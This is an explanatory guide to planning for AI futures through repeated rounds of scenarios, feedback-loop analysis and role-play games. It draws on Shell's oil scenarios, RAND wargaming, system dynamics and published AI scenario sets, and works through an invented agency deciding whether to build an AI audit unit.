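# Planning for AI futures with successive rounds of scenarios, feedback loops and simulation games

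## What scenario planning in rounds is and where it came from

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future. A group writes several accounts of how events could unfold and checks its decisions against all of them, whereas a conventional plan relies on one expected course of events. Defence analysts, companies and governments have used scenario planning since the middle of the twentieth century. A team that plans in rounds treats its first accounts as a draft. It looks for where they mislead, adds the reactions and knock-on effects the writers left out, has people role-play the situations, and rewrites the accounts before the decision is due.

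### The basic terms

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, though not necessarily the most likely one, which a team uses to test decisions. In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the American defence strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener describe it as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". They say that analysts do not use scenarios to predict, and they warn against considering only the most probable behaviour, because sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand keep occurring.

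A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and anyone can score it afterwards. Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) gives an example from the summer of 1981, when the median of five prominent forecasts was for American national product to grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, complained that forecasters are right often enough for managers to rely on them, and then miss the major shifts.

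Some of the future is nonetheless settled. A predetermined element is something already under way whose consequences have yet to appear. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can tell that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and further downstream some days later.

A round is one full pass of building, testing and revising a set of scenarios. A game is an exercise, run by a facilitator, in which people in roles make decisions that change how a scenario unfolds. In each turn of the game, the players choose actions and learn the results.

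A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. In a crowded restaurant, diners raise their voices to be heard, which makes the room louder, so everyone has to speak up again. This is a reinforcing loop, because it amplifies the change that started it. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when someone whose shower runs cold turns the tap towards hot until the water is warm enough. Old plumbing adds a delay, the time between a cause and its effect. The person feels no change, turns the tap further, finds the water scalding and turns it back too far, so the temperature swings even though they are trying to keep it steady.

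### Where the parts came from

Games are the oldest part of scenario planning in rounds. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, credits the modern wargame to Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian official who in 1811 built a table model of real terrain, with blocks for military units. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who looked up the likely losses in a table, rolled dice for the exact figure, and told each side only what it would have known in the field. Prussia first used the game to educate princes. In 1824 Reisswitz's son moved it onto ordinary maps. The chief of staff was bored when the demonstration began, but by the end he called the game training for war, and he soon ordered every garrison to play.

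Helmuth von Moltke, a later chief of staff, used the game differently, to prepare war plans. He took the students of the War College to a real invasion route and asked the most junior officer for a plan first, since few would contradict a senior one. Once the group had agreed on a plan, he split them into two equal teams to play it out against each other. The next day he had the local garrison march a few hundred men over the ground to check the timings. Prussia filed the plan for future use only after these tests.

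Scenarios in this sense came out of RAND, an American research organisation that worked on defence after the Second World War. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces them to the late 1950s and to doubts about what computers could settle. In a 1957 survey, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated statistical uncertainty, the random variation that a calculation can handle, from "real" uncertainty, which arises because people hold different assumptions and want different things. Kahn used scenarios to deal with real uncertainty. A scenario writer had to explain, step by step, how a situation could come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent, divert or advance it.

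Considering every actor's alternatives is already close to playing a game, and others at RAND were playing such games. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued games about foreign affairs for education, for testing a strategy before it is tried in reality, and for finding problems that need research. They reported that RAND's Social Science Division had by then spent five years on the procedure. Kahn left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, which from 1964 offered companies its reports and seminars on the future for between $5,000 and $25,000.

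Shell's planners knew Kahn's approach. Their own planning system, introduced in 1965, covered the next six years and assumed that existing trends would continue. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, date the company's first formal round of scenarios to November 1971 and count 34 rounds and updates up to 2013. The idea that a first set of scenarios is a necessary draft comes from Shell's work. Wack reports that his "first-generation" scenarios, which merely varied obvious uncertainties, gave managers nothing to act on, but that his team could not have built the later, useful ones without them. He thought it almost impossible to skip this stage. His account covers only one company, he was in charge of the work himself, and he had no comparison with a team that tried to skip the stage.

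Meanwhile, engineers had developed a way to calculate feedback. Jay Forrester, in *The beginning of system dynamics*, recalls that managers at General Electric could not explain why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half their staff. Forrester, who had worked on control mechanisms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how the firm made its hiring and inventory decisions. He drew columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, worked out how many people those rules would lead the firm to hire the following week, and used the new figures to repeat the calculation. The firm's own rules could make employment swing even if incoming orders stayed constant, much as the bather's own hand causes the swings in the shower. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*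 puts the employment cycle at three years and treats these hand calculations as the beginning of the field. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, regards Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as its founding work.

When Forrester and his colleagues studied a company on their own and then presented recommendations, managers usually accepted the advice as sound but returned to their old habits under daily pressure. He concluded that modelling changes how people think only if they take part in it. Wack reached much the same view at Shell, and it is one of the better reasons for adding a game to a set of written scenarios.

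Role-play about AI is recent. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reported two years of development and over 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues wrote in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that the same project, by then called Intelligence Rising, began in 2018. They drew on 43 further games, held between September 2020 and July 2024, in which players acted as governments and technology companies racing towards advanced AI.

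### The cycle in seven steps

The cycle described below combines practices from these three traditions, none of which supplies the whole procedure. Shell's planners wrote scenarios, diagnosed their faults and rewrote them. Forrester's students mapped and calculated feedback loops, and the gamers played simulation games. Most of the evidence for the cycle is about its separate parts.

1. Frame the decision. The team takes in a worry or a proposal from the people who have the power to act, and turns it into a choice with options, a deadline and a period over which the consequences matter. An invented national agency, for instance, has to decide whether to build a unit that audits AI systems. The team hands on the written question, with a note of what the decision makers already assume about the future.

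2. Write first-round scenarios. The writers take the question, pick a few obvious uncertainties, vary them, and produce a small set of simple accounts. They hand on the set together with the assumptions behind it.

3. Diagnose them. Reviewers take the set and look for outcomes that clash with predetermined elements, for actors who behave against their own interests, and for scenarios that make no difference to the choice. They hand on a list of faults and omissions.

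4. Add feedback and learning. Starting from that list, the team draws the loops and delays that the first accounts lacked. It also adds learning dynamics, the changes in how people and institutions act as they observe results and update their beliefs. Then it checks which developments support one another. It hands on fuller scenarios and the questions that it could not settle at a desk, most of them about what people would choose.

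5. Play. The facilitator takes one or more of these scenarios and the open questions, and gives players roles that bear on them. Somebody has to adjudicate, that is, decide what happens as a result of the players' actions. The facilitator hands on a record of the choices, the surprises and the disputes over whether a result was believable.

6. Revise. The team takes the record and works out which surprises reflect the world and which are products of the game's design. It changes the scenarios accordingly and either starts another round or stops. It hands on the revised set, with signposts: observable events or measures, chosen in advance, that show which scenario the world is moving towards.

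7. Decide. The decision makers take the revised set and compare their options across it. They may commit in full, commit to a smaller first stage, or wait. They hand on the decision, its reasons, and the signposts that would make them reopen it.

### Why AI strains a single pass

One set of scenarios can be enough when its subject changes little while the plan takes effect, but AI capabilities can change within the planning period. An agency that needs two years to recruit and equip its auditors may be preparing them for systems that nobody has built yet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that states and the public will keep catching up with the impacts of the last generation of AI unless they regulate the rate of progress or invest in anticipating it. This conclusion is weak evidence about the real speed of progress, because it is the judgement of three facilitators who had spent four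 years watching a game designed to include rapid progress. It is more telling that, after those four years, they were still unprepared at a gut level when such progress arrived in a real product with little warning.

AI may also speed up its own development. If AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, each advance can bring the next one sooner, creating a reinforcing loop. Writers of a first set of scenarios tend to set the pace of progress in advance as either slow or fast, but in such a loop the pace changes in response to events in the scenario, including some that the decision maker causes.

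AI's future also depends on how a few firms and states react to one another. Avin and colleagues take from E. A. Parson three conditions under which role-play is suitable. The outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. AI policy clearly meets all three. An author working alone has to invent how each actor would respond to the others. Green, Graefe and Armstrong, whose research Avin and colleagues cite, found that both experts and novices were poor at forecasting decisions in conflicts when simply asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position.

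Each round takes time, and the world changes while the team works. Shell completed 34 rounds and updates over about four decades, fewer than one a year, and by 2013 it had dropped its regular schedule and was revising its scenarios as needed. A team planning for AI will probably need to move faster, which is a reason to keep rounds small.

### Predicting, testing a decision and training people

People run scenarios and games for purposes that they easily confuse, and an exercise can succeed at one while it fails at another.

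Showing that a method predicts well requires a record of its forecasts scored against what happened, preferably alongside the record of a simpler method. A single game cannot provide this, because it produces one path through events and no probabilities. Research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong supports the use of role-play for the narrower task of predicting decisions in conflicts. Groups who took the roles of the parties and interacted with each other predicted the actual decisions much more accurately than people who had only imagined those roles. This does not show that players can foresee which technologies will exist in ten years.

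Shell's scenarios are sometimes praised as forecasts, though they had a different purpose. One member of the scenario team recalled that when colleagues praised the team for getting the oil price right, its members answered that they were "personal trainers", not forecasters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the common view that scenarios helped Shell do significantly better than others in its sector after the 1973 oil shock. Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work, found no solid example of Shell having anticipated developments better than other companies. Both had worked at Shell, Wilkinson on the scenario team, so they had little reason to understate its foresight. Both claims can be true, because a company may respond faster to a shock without having foreseen it any better.

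Someone who uses an exercise to test a decision needs to show that it exposed a real weakness in a plan and that the people in charge acted on it. Moltke's marching soldiers are a good model because they checked one assumption of the plan against actual ground. A test of this kind can be worthwhile even if none of the scenarios comes true. Wack held his own work to part of this standard and judged it harshly. By his account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard after the presentations of 1972. Avin and colleagues name exploring possible futures as an aim alongside training. Such exploration can inform a test, but without a decision in view it is hard to say what would count as failure.

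If an exercise is meant to train people, the evidence should show what participants can do afterwards that they could not do before, or that similar people who never played cannot do. Most players told Avin and colleagues that they would like to play again, but enjoyment is little evidence of learning. Forrester's account of a New York city official is stronger evidence, though still ambiguous. The official fiercely attacked Forrester's argument that low-cost housing made inner-city poverty worse, came to accept it over about five hours of sessions, and told a journalist two years later that he was still convinced. The lesson lasted, but it may not have been correct, as the System Dynamics Society calls the model behind it very controversial. A vivid exercise based on a wrong model could teach a mistake that lasts just as long.

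## Building the first set of scenarios

The invented national agency begins the first round with a decision it must make in early 2027 about whether to build a 200-person audit unit to check that AI systems behave as their developers claim. The agency wants to know how well the unit would serve it through 2030.

### From the decision to the driving forces

The team writes down the decision, the options and the name of the person who will choose. Here the agency's director will choose whether to approve the whole unit, start with a smaller one, or wait.

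The team then asks what the director already takes for granted. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, use the term "ghost scenario" for the assumptions about the future, often unwritten, behind an organisation's current strategy. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions, many of them about the supply of raw materials. The ghost scenario behind the proposal for the audit unit is that developers will let the auditors see their strongest models, and that the methods auditors learn in 2028 will still work on the models of 2030.

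The agency next chooses the horizon, the date at which the scenarios end. If it needs two years to recruit and equip its auditors, the unit starts full work in early 2029, so a horizon of end-2030 leaves nearly two years to see whether the unit is useful. A later date can help people think more freely. Unum, a British insurer that Ramírez and colleagues also describe, was writing a strategy for 2030 but set its scenarios in 2040 for this reason. The agency keeps to 2030 because AI scenarios set as far ahead as 2040 could include almost anything.

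The team can now list the driving forces, meaning the trends and events outside the agency's control that could change how well the unit works. The agency's list includes the pace of AI progress, relations between the leading states, developers' willingness to cooperate, the supply of qualified auditors, public opinion and the government's budget.

In *Driver Mapping*, a worksheet from the UK's Government Office for Science, a group charts each force by how much it matters and how certain its outcome is. Important forces whose outcomes are certain are called predetermined elements, and they belong in every scenario. For the agency, one of these is the supply of senior auditors, because almost anyone who will have the right degree and several years' experience by 2030 is already at work or at university. The group then varies the important forces whose outcomes are uncertain from one scenario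 to the next.

The team leaves the audit unit out of the scenarios, because a scenario in which the unit had already made AI safer would be biased towards building it. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, likewise omits any intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test different policies against the same background. However, without the unit, the first set of scenarios cannot show how anyone would react to it.

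### Three ways to combine the uncertainties

The simplest form is the two-by-two grid. As FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* explains, the team picks two factors that rank high for both importance and uncertainty, treats each as a scale with two extremes, and writes contrasting scenarios from the combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses advances in AI and trends in talent as its two factors. A grid suits a first round because a group can draw one up in a workshop and a director can remember four scenarios. It works best when two uncertainties clearly outweigh the rest. FoAM warns that the method tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present.

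The two ends of each scale need to be chosen carefully. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that utopias and dystopias can take all the attention, so that nobody maps the space between them. GO-Science avoids this by setting the ends of its scales relative to the present. Even at its lowest capability score, AI systems in 2030 are substantially better than those of 2026.

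When more than two uncertainties matter, the team can use morphological analysis, drawing up a table with one column for each uncertainty and listing its possible states underneath. A scenario takes one state from every column, so the number of combinations is the product of the number of states in each column. Five uncertainties with two states each give 32 combinations, nine give 512, and seven with six states each give 279,936.

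Nobody can read that many scenarios, so analysts compare the states two at a time and ask whether each pair can coexist. Swemorph's *List of Terms pertaining to Morphological Analysis* calls this cross-consistency assessment. Nine columns make 36 pairs of columns, and with two states in each column, every pair of columns has four pairs of states to check, for a total of 144 judgements. Each pair of states that the analysts reject rules out a quarter of all the combinations, or 128 of the 512. This saves a lot of reading, but one mistaken rejection also discards 128 futures that nobody has looked at, so the team should write down its reason for every rejection.

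GO-Science used this form for its first set of AI scenarios, in 2023. Five uncertainties gave 32 combinations, consistency checks reduced them to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the project. For the 2026 edition, the office kept broadly the same uncertainties but separated AI's effect on jobs from how much people use AI, and it rewrote every scenario.

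The third form is a single detailed path. The writer describes what seems most likely to happen next, then what would follow from that, and so on until the scenario's end date. One example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which influenced the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. A later one is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. Where an event could go either way, the writer can split the path into branches.

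A detailed path suits decisions that depend on timing, such as whether auditors will be in place before a particular capability arrives. It also gives the players of a game a concrete situation to start from. But it is close to a forecast, and readers may plan only for that path. A path of ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening in full.

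Whichever form the team chooses, the writers have to turn a combination such as "slow progress, no dominant company" into a dated chain of events in which each event gives somebody a reason to act. Plateau, the slowest scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, is an example. In early 2027 FrontierAI, an invented company, stakes its future on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the new model is only slightly better, and investors desert the industry. In the other the run succeeds, and a rival called OmniAI releases a comparable model that anyone can download and modify. By December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack companies and local governments. Readers can disagree with any link in such a chain more easily than with a general description of the world in 2030.

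### How the Centre for Future Generations built its set

CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its staff took evidence from published work on AI trends, including Epoch AI's research on computing power, Stanford's AI Index and the *International AI Safety Report*. They also studied earlier scenario projects by Shell, the RAND Corporation and climate researchers.

The first set of scenarios began with 25 factors, each chosen because a change in it could alter a major decision, for instance by redirecting billions in investment. These were cut to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Public backlash was removed because it matters mainly by making other factors on the list, such as a treaty, more likely. Job losses were removed because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

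Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question, most with a definite threshold. Automated AI research counts as achieved once AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A safety agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, accept binding limits on developing the most powerful models. Other questions concern safeguards against misuse, the control of very capable systems, and how far ahead the leading developer is. The thresholds also let someone check later which answers have come true.

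Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out, and CFG published four such rules. One excludes scenarios with an arms race but no automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority until it could improve itself rapidly. Another excludes scenarios in which powerful downloadable models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG left these out because scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy, not because it considered a future without large-scale misuse unlikely. Since this selection deliberately favours bad outcomes, counting the bad endings would give a misleading estimate of how dangerous AI is. The coding printed beside the misuse rule is also reversed, so it excludes the case CFG meant to keep. A second person checking the list against the written reasons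 would probably have caught the error.

Together, the four published rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The staff then grouped these into about ten storylines, the number they had in mind from the start because they thought readers could not take in more. Unless they also used unpublished rules, they relied on their own judgement to decide which futures were the same story. Morphological analysis lets readers inspect part of the selection, but another team with the same table could easily have ended with a different ten.

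Twenty experts commented on the drafts, in writing and in online discussions. CFG invited people from universities, government and civil society, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with the industry. It asked them whether the scenarios were plausible and what was missing. It also asked some of them about their specialties, for example biosecurity experts about biological weapons.

The staff had assumed that an AI arms race between states would end in open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff between several powers was just as credible, so the Arms Race scenario now has both endings. Because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had released competitive models, the staff also rewrote one ending of the fastest scenario so that many developers in different countries share the lead. The finished set has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG decided not to give them probabilities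 because it wanted readers to think about every path and the decisions that lead to it.

This is a sensible way to choose endings, because disagreement between informed people is a good sign that a path could divide. But the reviewers were not a cross-section of opinion. Several belonged to groups that write AI scenarios, including the AI Futures Project, and some of those invited could not take part fully.

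### A comparison with the OECD's scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper that does not represent the organisation's official views, presents a different kind of scenario set. Its four scenarios vary only the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has two variants, an explanation of how the world gets there and, in most cases, a historical parallel. The parallel for stalling is the passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

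These scenarios are stronger than CFG's on evidence. Each comes with reasons to believe it, reasons to doubt it, and scores for the AI systems of 2030 on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects. An agency could use the scores to work out what its auditors would have to test. But no companies or governments act in these scenarios, and politics appears only as something that might speed up or slow down progress. If the agency wants to know whether a foreign developer would let its auditors in, it will learn more from CFG's stories.

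Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities either. Their experts mostly expected performance in line with the two middle scenarios, although all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Points of agreement between the two sets of scenarios are weaker evidence than they seem, because Hobbs and Docherty had both advised CFG on its scenarios.

The slow scenarios in both sets became outdated quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their stalled future, the AI systems of 2030 can complete software tasks that take a human expert four hours, succeeding about half the time. According to GO-Science, leading systems had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. CFG's Plateau scenario also has progress flattening during 2026. The 12-hour figure covers only software engineering, and progress could still stall at a higher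 level, so a slow scenario is still worth including, but its slowdown needs to start later. In both of GO-Science's slow scenarios, progress does not slow until after 2028, and the agency can use that date.

### A faster procedure with AI

CFG took eight months, and an organisation with a budget deadline may have only two. Ramírez and colleagues recommend starting from the ghost scenario. Planners draw its assumptions from company documents and interviews, choose three to five with senior management, and write only scenarios that contradict those. Generative AI helps with research and drafting.

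Unum's planners started in January 2025. They narrowed the work to two assumptions: whether AI would mostly replace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene. They used language models to find sources on 15 topics and then read the sources themselves. At a one-day workshop in February, groups received cards with opposing claims and worked out a sequence of events that could lead to a given outcome in 2040. A language model turned the results into stories, and the planners also used AI to make three-minute videos. In March, the executives saw the full set. It contained the ghost scenario and three alternatives, so it looks much like a two-by-two grid with the company's own expectations in one corner.

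AI saved less time than this schedule suggests. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that it cut the time needed by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum, but only for producing the narratives and videos. Much of the remaining speed probably comes from examining so few assumptions. Two of the four authors work at the companies concerned, and the team did not compare the results with those of a slower process.

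A team that takes the shortcut of starting with managers' assumptions may miss developments that matter to the agency but that managers have no assumptions about. A long list like CFG's gives those developments at least a chance of turning up. Drafting with a language model carries a different risk. A person who has to explain why one government would respond to another in 2028 may realize that it wouldn't, but a model can write a fluent explanation whether or not it would. Unum left that reasoning to the people in its workshop. Its videos helped executives understand each scenario, but they could also make a weak one more convincing.

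People can reasonably write the chain of events themselves and use the model to search for sources, find objections to a draft and improve the prose. Fazer asked its model for reasons a scenario might be implausible, then had outside experts review the descriptions and check the data behind them.

### The agency's first four scenarios

The agency's team chooses a grid because it expects to rewrite the scenarios anyway. The grid combines the pace of AI progress with relations between the leading states to give four invented scenarios. Progress is fast if, before the end of 2029, AI systems do most of the research on their successors, and slow if people still have to direct that research at the end of 2030. Relations count as agreement if the leading states accept common rules for testing powerful models, and as rivalry if they do not.

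- *Sprint* (fast progress, rivalry). In 2028 the leading states place their largest AI developers under military protection, and the developers stop showing their strongest models to foreign auditors. By mid-2029 AI systems do most of the research on their successors, and new models appear every few weeks. At the end of 2030 the agency's auditors are still examining models that the developers have already replaced.

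- *Joint inspection* (fast progress, agreement). In 2028 an attack carried out by AI agents shuts down payment systems in several countries, and the leading states agree to test powerful models before release. In 2029 they open a shared testing centre and invite other countries to send inspectors, while AI systems take over most AI research. By the end of 2030 the centre has hired away many of the agency's best auditors.

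- *Closed blocs* (slow progress, rivalry). After 2028 new models bring only small improvements, and the leading states forbid their companies to sell AI to each other's allies. During 2029 hospitals and ministries buy whatever their own bloc offers, and developers refuse to document their models for outsiders. At the end of 2030 the agency has plenty of familiar systems to audit but little information about how their makers built them.

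- *Common standard* (slow progress, agreement). After 2028 progress slows, and the leading states adopt a single standard for auditing AI. In 2029 private firms train auditors to that standard and begin to sell audits. By the end of 2030 the agency's 200 staff mostly check the private firms' reports, which a much smaller office could do.

The team sends the four scenarios to its reviewers, along with the assumptions behind them. The team assumes that pace and relations vary independently, that the supply of senior auditors stays tight in all four scenarios, and that nothing the agency does affects the developers or the leading states.

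## How first-round scenarios mislead

Reviewers of the agency's four scenarios are looking for places where the set could lead the director to a bad decision. Shell's first scenarios had the same problem, and Wack describes how the company's planners rebuilt the set twice in two years.

### Shell's scenarios from France to the rapids

Around 1970, Wack worked for Shell's French company, which faced two obvious uncertainties. One was how much natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be available in France. The other was whether France would keep an oil regime that favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share. His first four scenarios combined a large or small supply of gas with an unchanged or liberalised regime. They suggested simple strategies that conflicted with one another, so managers were no closer to choosing. Describing each scenario in as much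 detail as a normal company plan would also have almost quadrupled the planners' work.

The four scenarios that top management saw in London in 1971 were more ambitious. One continued Shell's existing forecasts without surprises. In another, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax take when their Teheran agreement with the companies came up for renegotiation in 1975. In a third, the rate of economic growth halved, and in a fourth, demand shifted from oil to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but by Wack's account the managers could do nothing with them. He did not think that uncertainty scared the managers, because they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. But they could use geological theory and comparisons with similar rock structures to choose where to drill, while the scenarios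 gave them no such basis for judgement.

The planners then studied the people who would have to act for each scenario to come true. They expected Iran to find more oil than it pumped for about five years. After that its reserves would shrink, and it would do better by raising prices than by raising output. By the oil companies' reasoning, Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but this would earn its government more than it could usefully spend. Money in the bank would lose value to inflation, so the Saudis had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. The consuming countries, meanwhile, needed more and more imports. American oil production had already peaked, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20 per cent a year.

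This study settled much of what the 1971 scenarios had left open. Producers would limit output and prices would rise, but nobody knew when, by how much, or how governments would respond.

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, at the time of the Teheran renegotiation. In one version private companies dealt with the disruption, in another governments intervened, and in the last nobody solved the problem and an energy crisis followed. In the B family there was enough oil. The planners did not believe in the B scenarios, and wrote them to show managers how much they took for granted in their own expectations. One required ten years of low growth, which no government would accept. In another the world muddled through. They had no argument for it, but kept it because the worst does not always happen.

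They called the remaining B scenario "three miracles". The first was that exploration would find enough oil in every oil province. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each province, so even with only three independent provinces, the chance of success in all of them was less than 3 per cent. The second was that the producers would pump as much as their customers wanted, against their own interests. The third was that nothing would go wrong. The world would have no spare production capacity, so there could be no wars in the region, no accidents and no unusual peaks in demand.

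The B family got management's attention because it undermined assumptions that many managers relied on. Management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and had Shell warn the governments of the main consuming countries. Yet in the following months, no more than a third of the critical decision centres really acted on the scenarios. Wack was shocked. He concluded that managers choose among the options they can see within their own picture of the business, and that scenarios don't affect their choices unless that picture changes. He also came to think the 1972 set was clumsy because six scenarios were far too many and none had a proper name.

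For 1973, the planners made the disruption their expected future. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water round the bend, and called the coming years "the rapids". They dropped the B family and added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by 5 and by 15 years, the typical times for bringing a new oil facility into service and for paying it off. Managers could then work out how much they would regret having prepared too early. The planners also told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners and shippers that they would be working in a low-growth industry.

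The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973. Wack says that year's scenarios succeeded because they met managers' deepest concerns, and that the events of October soon convinced anyone who still doubted. The redesign and the embargo came so close together that nobody can tell how much of the change at Shell was due to better scenarios.

### The dispute over Shell's success

Shell (2013) lists the 1973 oil shock as a "scenario success" in its anniversary book. The management magazine strategy+business repeats the common view that the energy-crisis scenarios helped Shell prosper more than its rivals. It adds that Shell often seemed to ignore its scenarios' warnings, and that heeding them might have helped it avoid some very expensive failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s.

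Historians disagree about whether the scenarios affected Shell's business. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they changed the company's operations and sees the method more as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, agrees that Wack and his colleagues promoted their own legend, but finds evidence in Wack's papers that his forecasts influenced the company.

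Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that Shell's 1971 work had considered that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power. He says this led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, a maker of nuclear reactors, in 1973. The purchase was a costly mistake. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981. If Jefferson is right, Wack was wrong to say that no action could follow from the 1971 scenarios.

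Judged as forecasts, the scenarios were right that oil prices would rise but underestimated how far. The highest price in the January 1973 set was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson had guessed $10 to $12 before he joined Shell, and says the actual rise was in line with his expectations. Turnbull reports that Shell was not the only oil company to warn governments of shortages.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that scenarios influenced decisions at Shell, including a bad one, but poor evidence that they gave Shell an advantage over its rivals. Showing an advantage would require comparing Shell with a similar company that had the same information but no scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers claim direct business value only for Shell's narrower scenarios, such as those about one project or one country, and say the global ones helped "only indirectly".

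### Faults a reviewer can find at a desk

The French grid varied only obvious uncertainties. Reviewers can suspect this fault when the scenarios could have been written without any research, or when decision makers read them and ask what they are supposed to do with them. To correct it, the team asks what would decide each uncertainty, and then what would decide that, until it reaches something already under way. Shell's planners treated the price of oil as uncertain until they looked at what each producer would do with its oil revenue.

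Writers also tend to treat linked factors as independent. A two-by-two grid gives equal space to all four combinations, even if one of them could hardly happen. The reviewers should ask of each pair of factors whether knowing how one turned out would change their estimate of the other. If it would, the writers have to explain the link or drop a factor, as the Centre for Future Generations did when it removed public backlash from its list. When there are too many pairs to keep in mind, a scoring method called cross-impact balance can check them together.

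In some scenarios an actor loses money or power year after year and never changes course, as Saudi Arabia would have had to do in the three-miracles scenario. Somebody on the team should argue that actor's side, as Wack's planners did when they considered Iran's likely policy and concluded that "we would behave the same way". This is harder than it sounds. The same planners toured the capitals of the consuming countries to warn of a crisis, and by 1973 they had concluded that those governments would react only after it happened.

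Smooth trends are easy to spot because their lines run to the end of the chart without a bend. A Shell study in January 1971 treated oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985, as inconceivable. A reviewer should look for a limit that the trend is approaching. In the oil market the limit was spare capacity, because once it ran out, producers could no longer make up for a small war or a broken pipeline, and either would cause a shortage. The scenario writers can then try breaking the trend at several dates. Shell's planners simulated the oil shock before, during and after an economic downturn, so the company prepared for a much worse decline than it would otherwise have expected.

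The remaining fault is in the reader as much as in the text. People mistake a vivid story for a likely one.

### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

If a scenario has eight independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the whole scenario has a 17 per cent chance. Even at 90 per cent a step, the chance is only 43 per cent. A reader who finds each step reasonable may well think the whole scenario will probably happen.

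The steps in a scenario are usually connected. If 80 per cent is the chance of each step once all the earlier steps have happened, it already includes the connections, and the chance of all eight steps happening is still 17 per cent. If the writers judged each step on its own, the answer changes. Suppose AI research is equally likely to turn out easy, with a 95 per cent chance for every step, or hard, with a 65 per cent chance for every step. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance on average, but the chance of all eight happening rises to about 35 per cent because they tend to succeed or fail together. However strong the connection, the sequence can never be more likely than its least likely step. Connections can also lower the chance of the whole sequence, for instance when an early treaty makes a later arms race less likely.

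These figures give the chance of one exact path, not of its ending. Auditors could lose access to the strongest models in many ways, and the chance of that ending is the combined chance of all of them. A dated path such as *AI 2027* lets people check each step against events, but the ending could still happen if a step does not occur as predicted.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, yet 85 per cent of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

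They found the same pattern in forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, so adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Students made the same kind of error when asked about a deadly flood in North America. Those asked about a flood caused by an earthquake in California gave an estimate of 3.1 per cent, while those asked about a flood from any cause gave 2.2 per cent.

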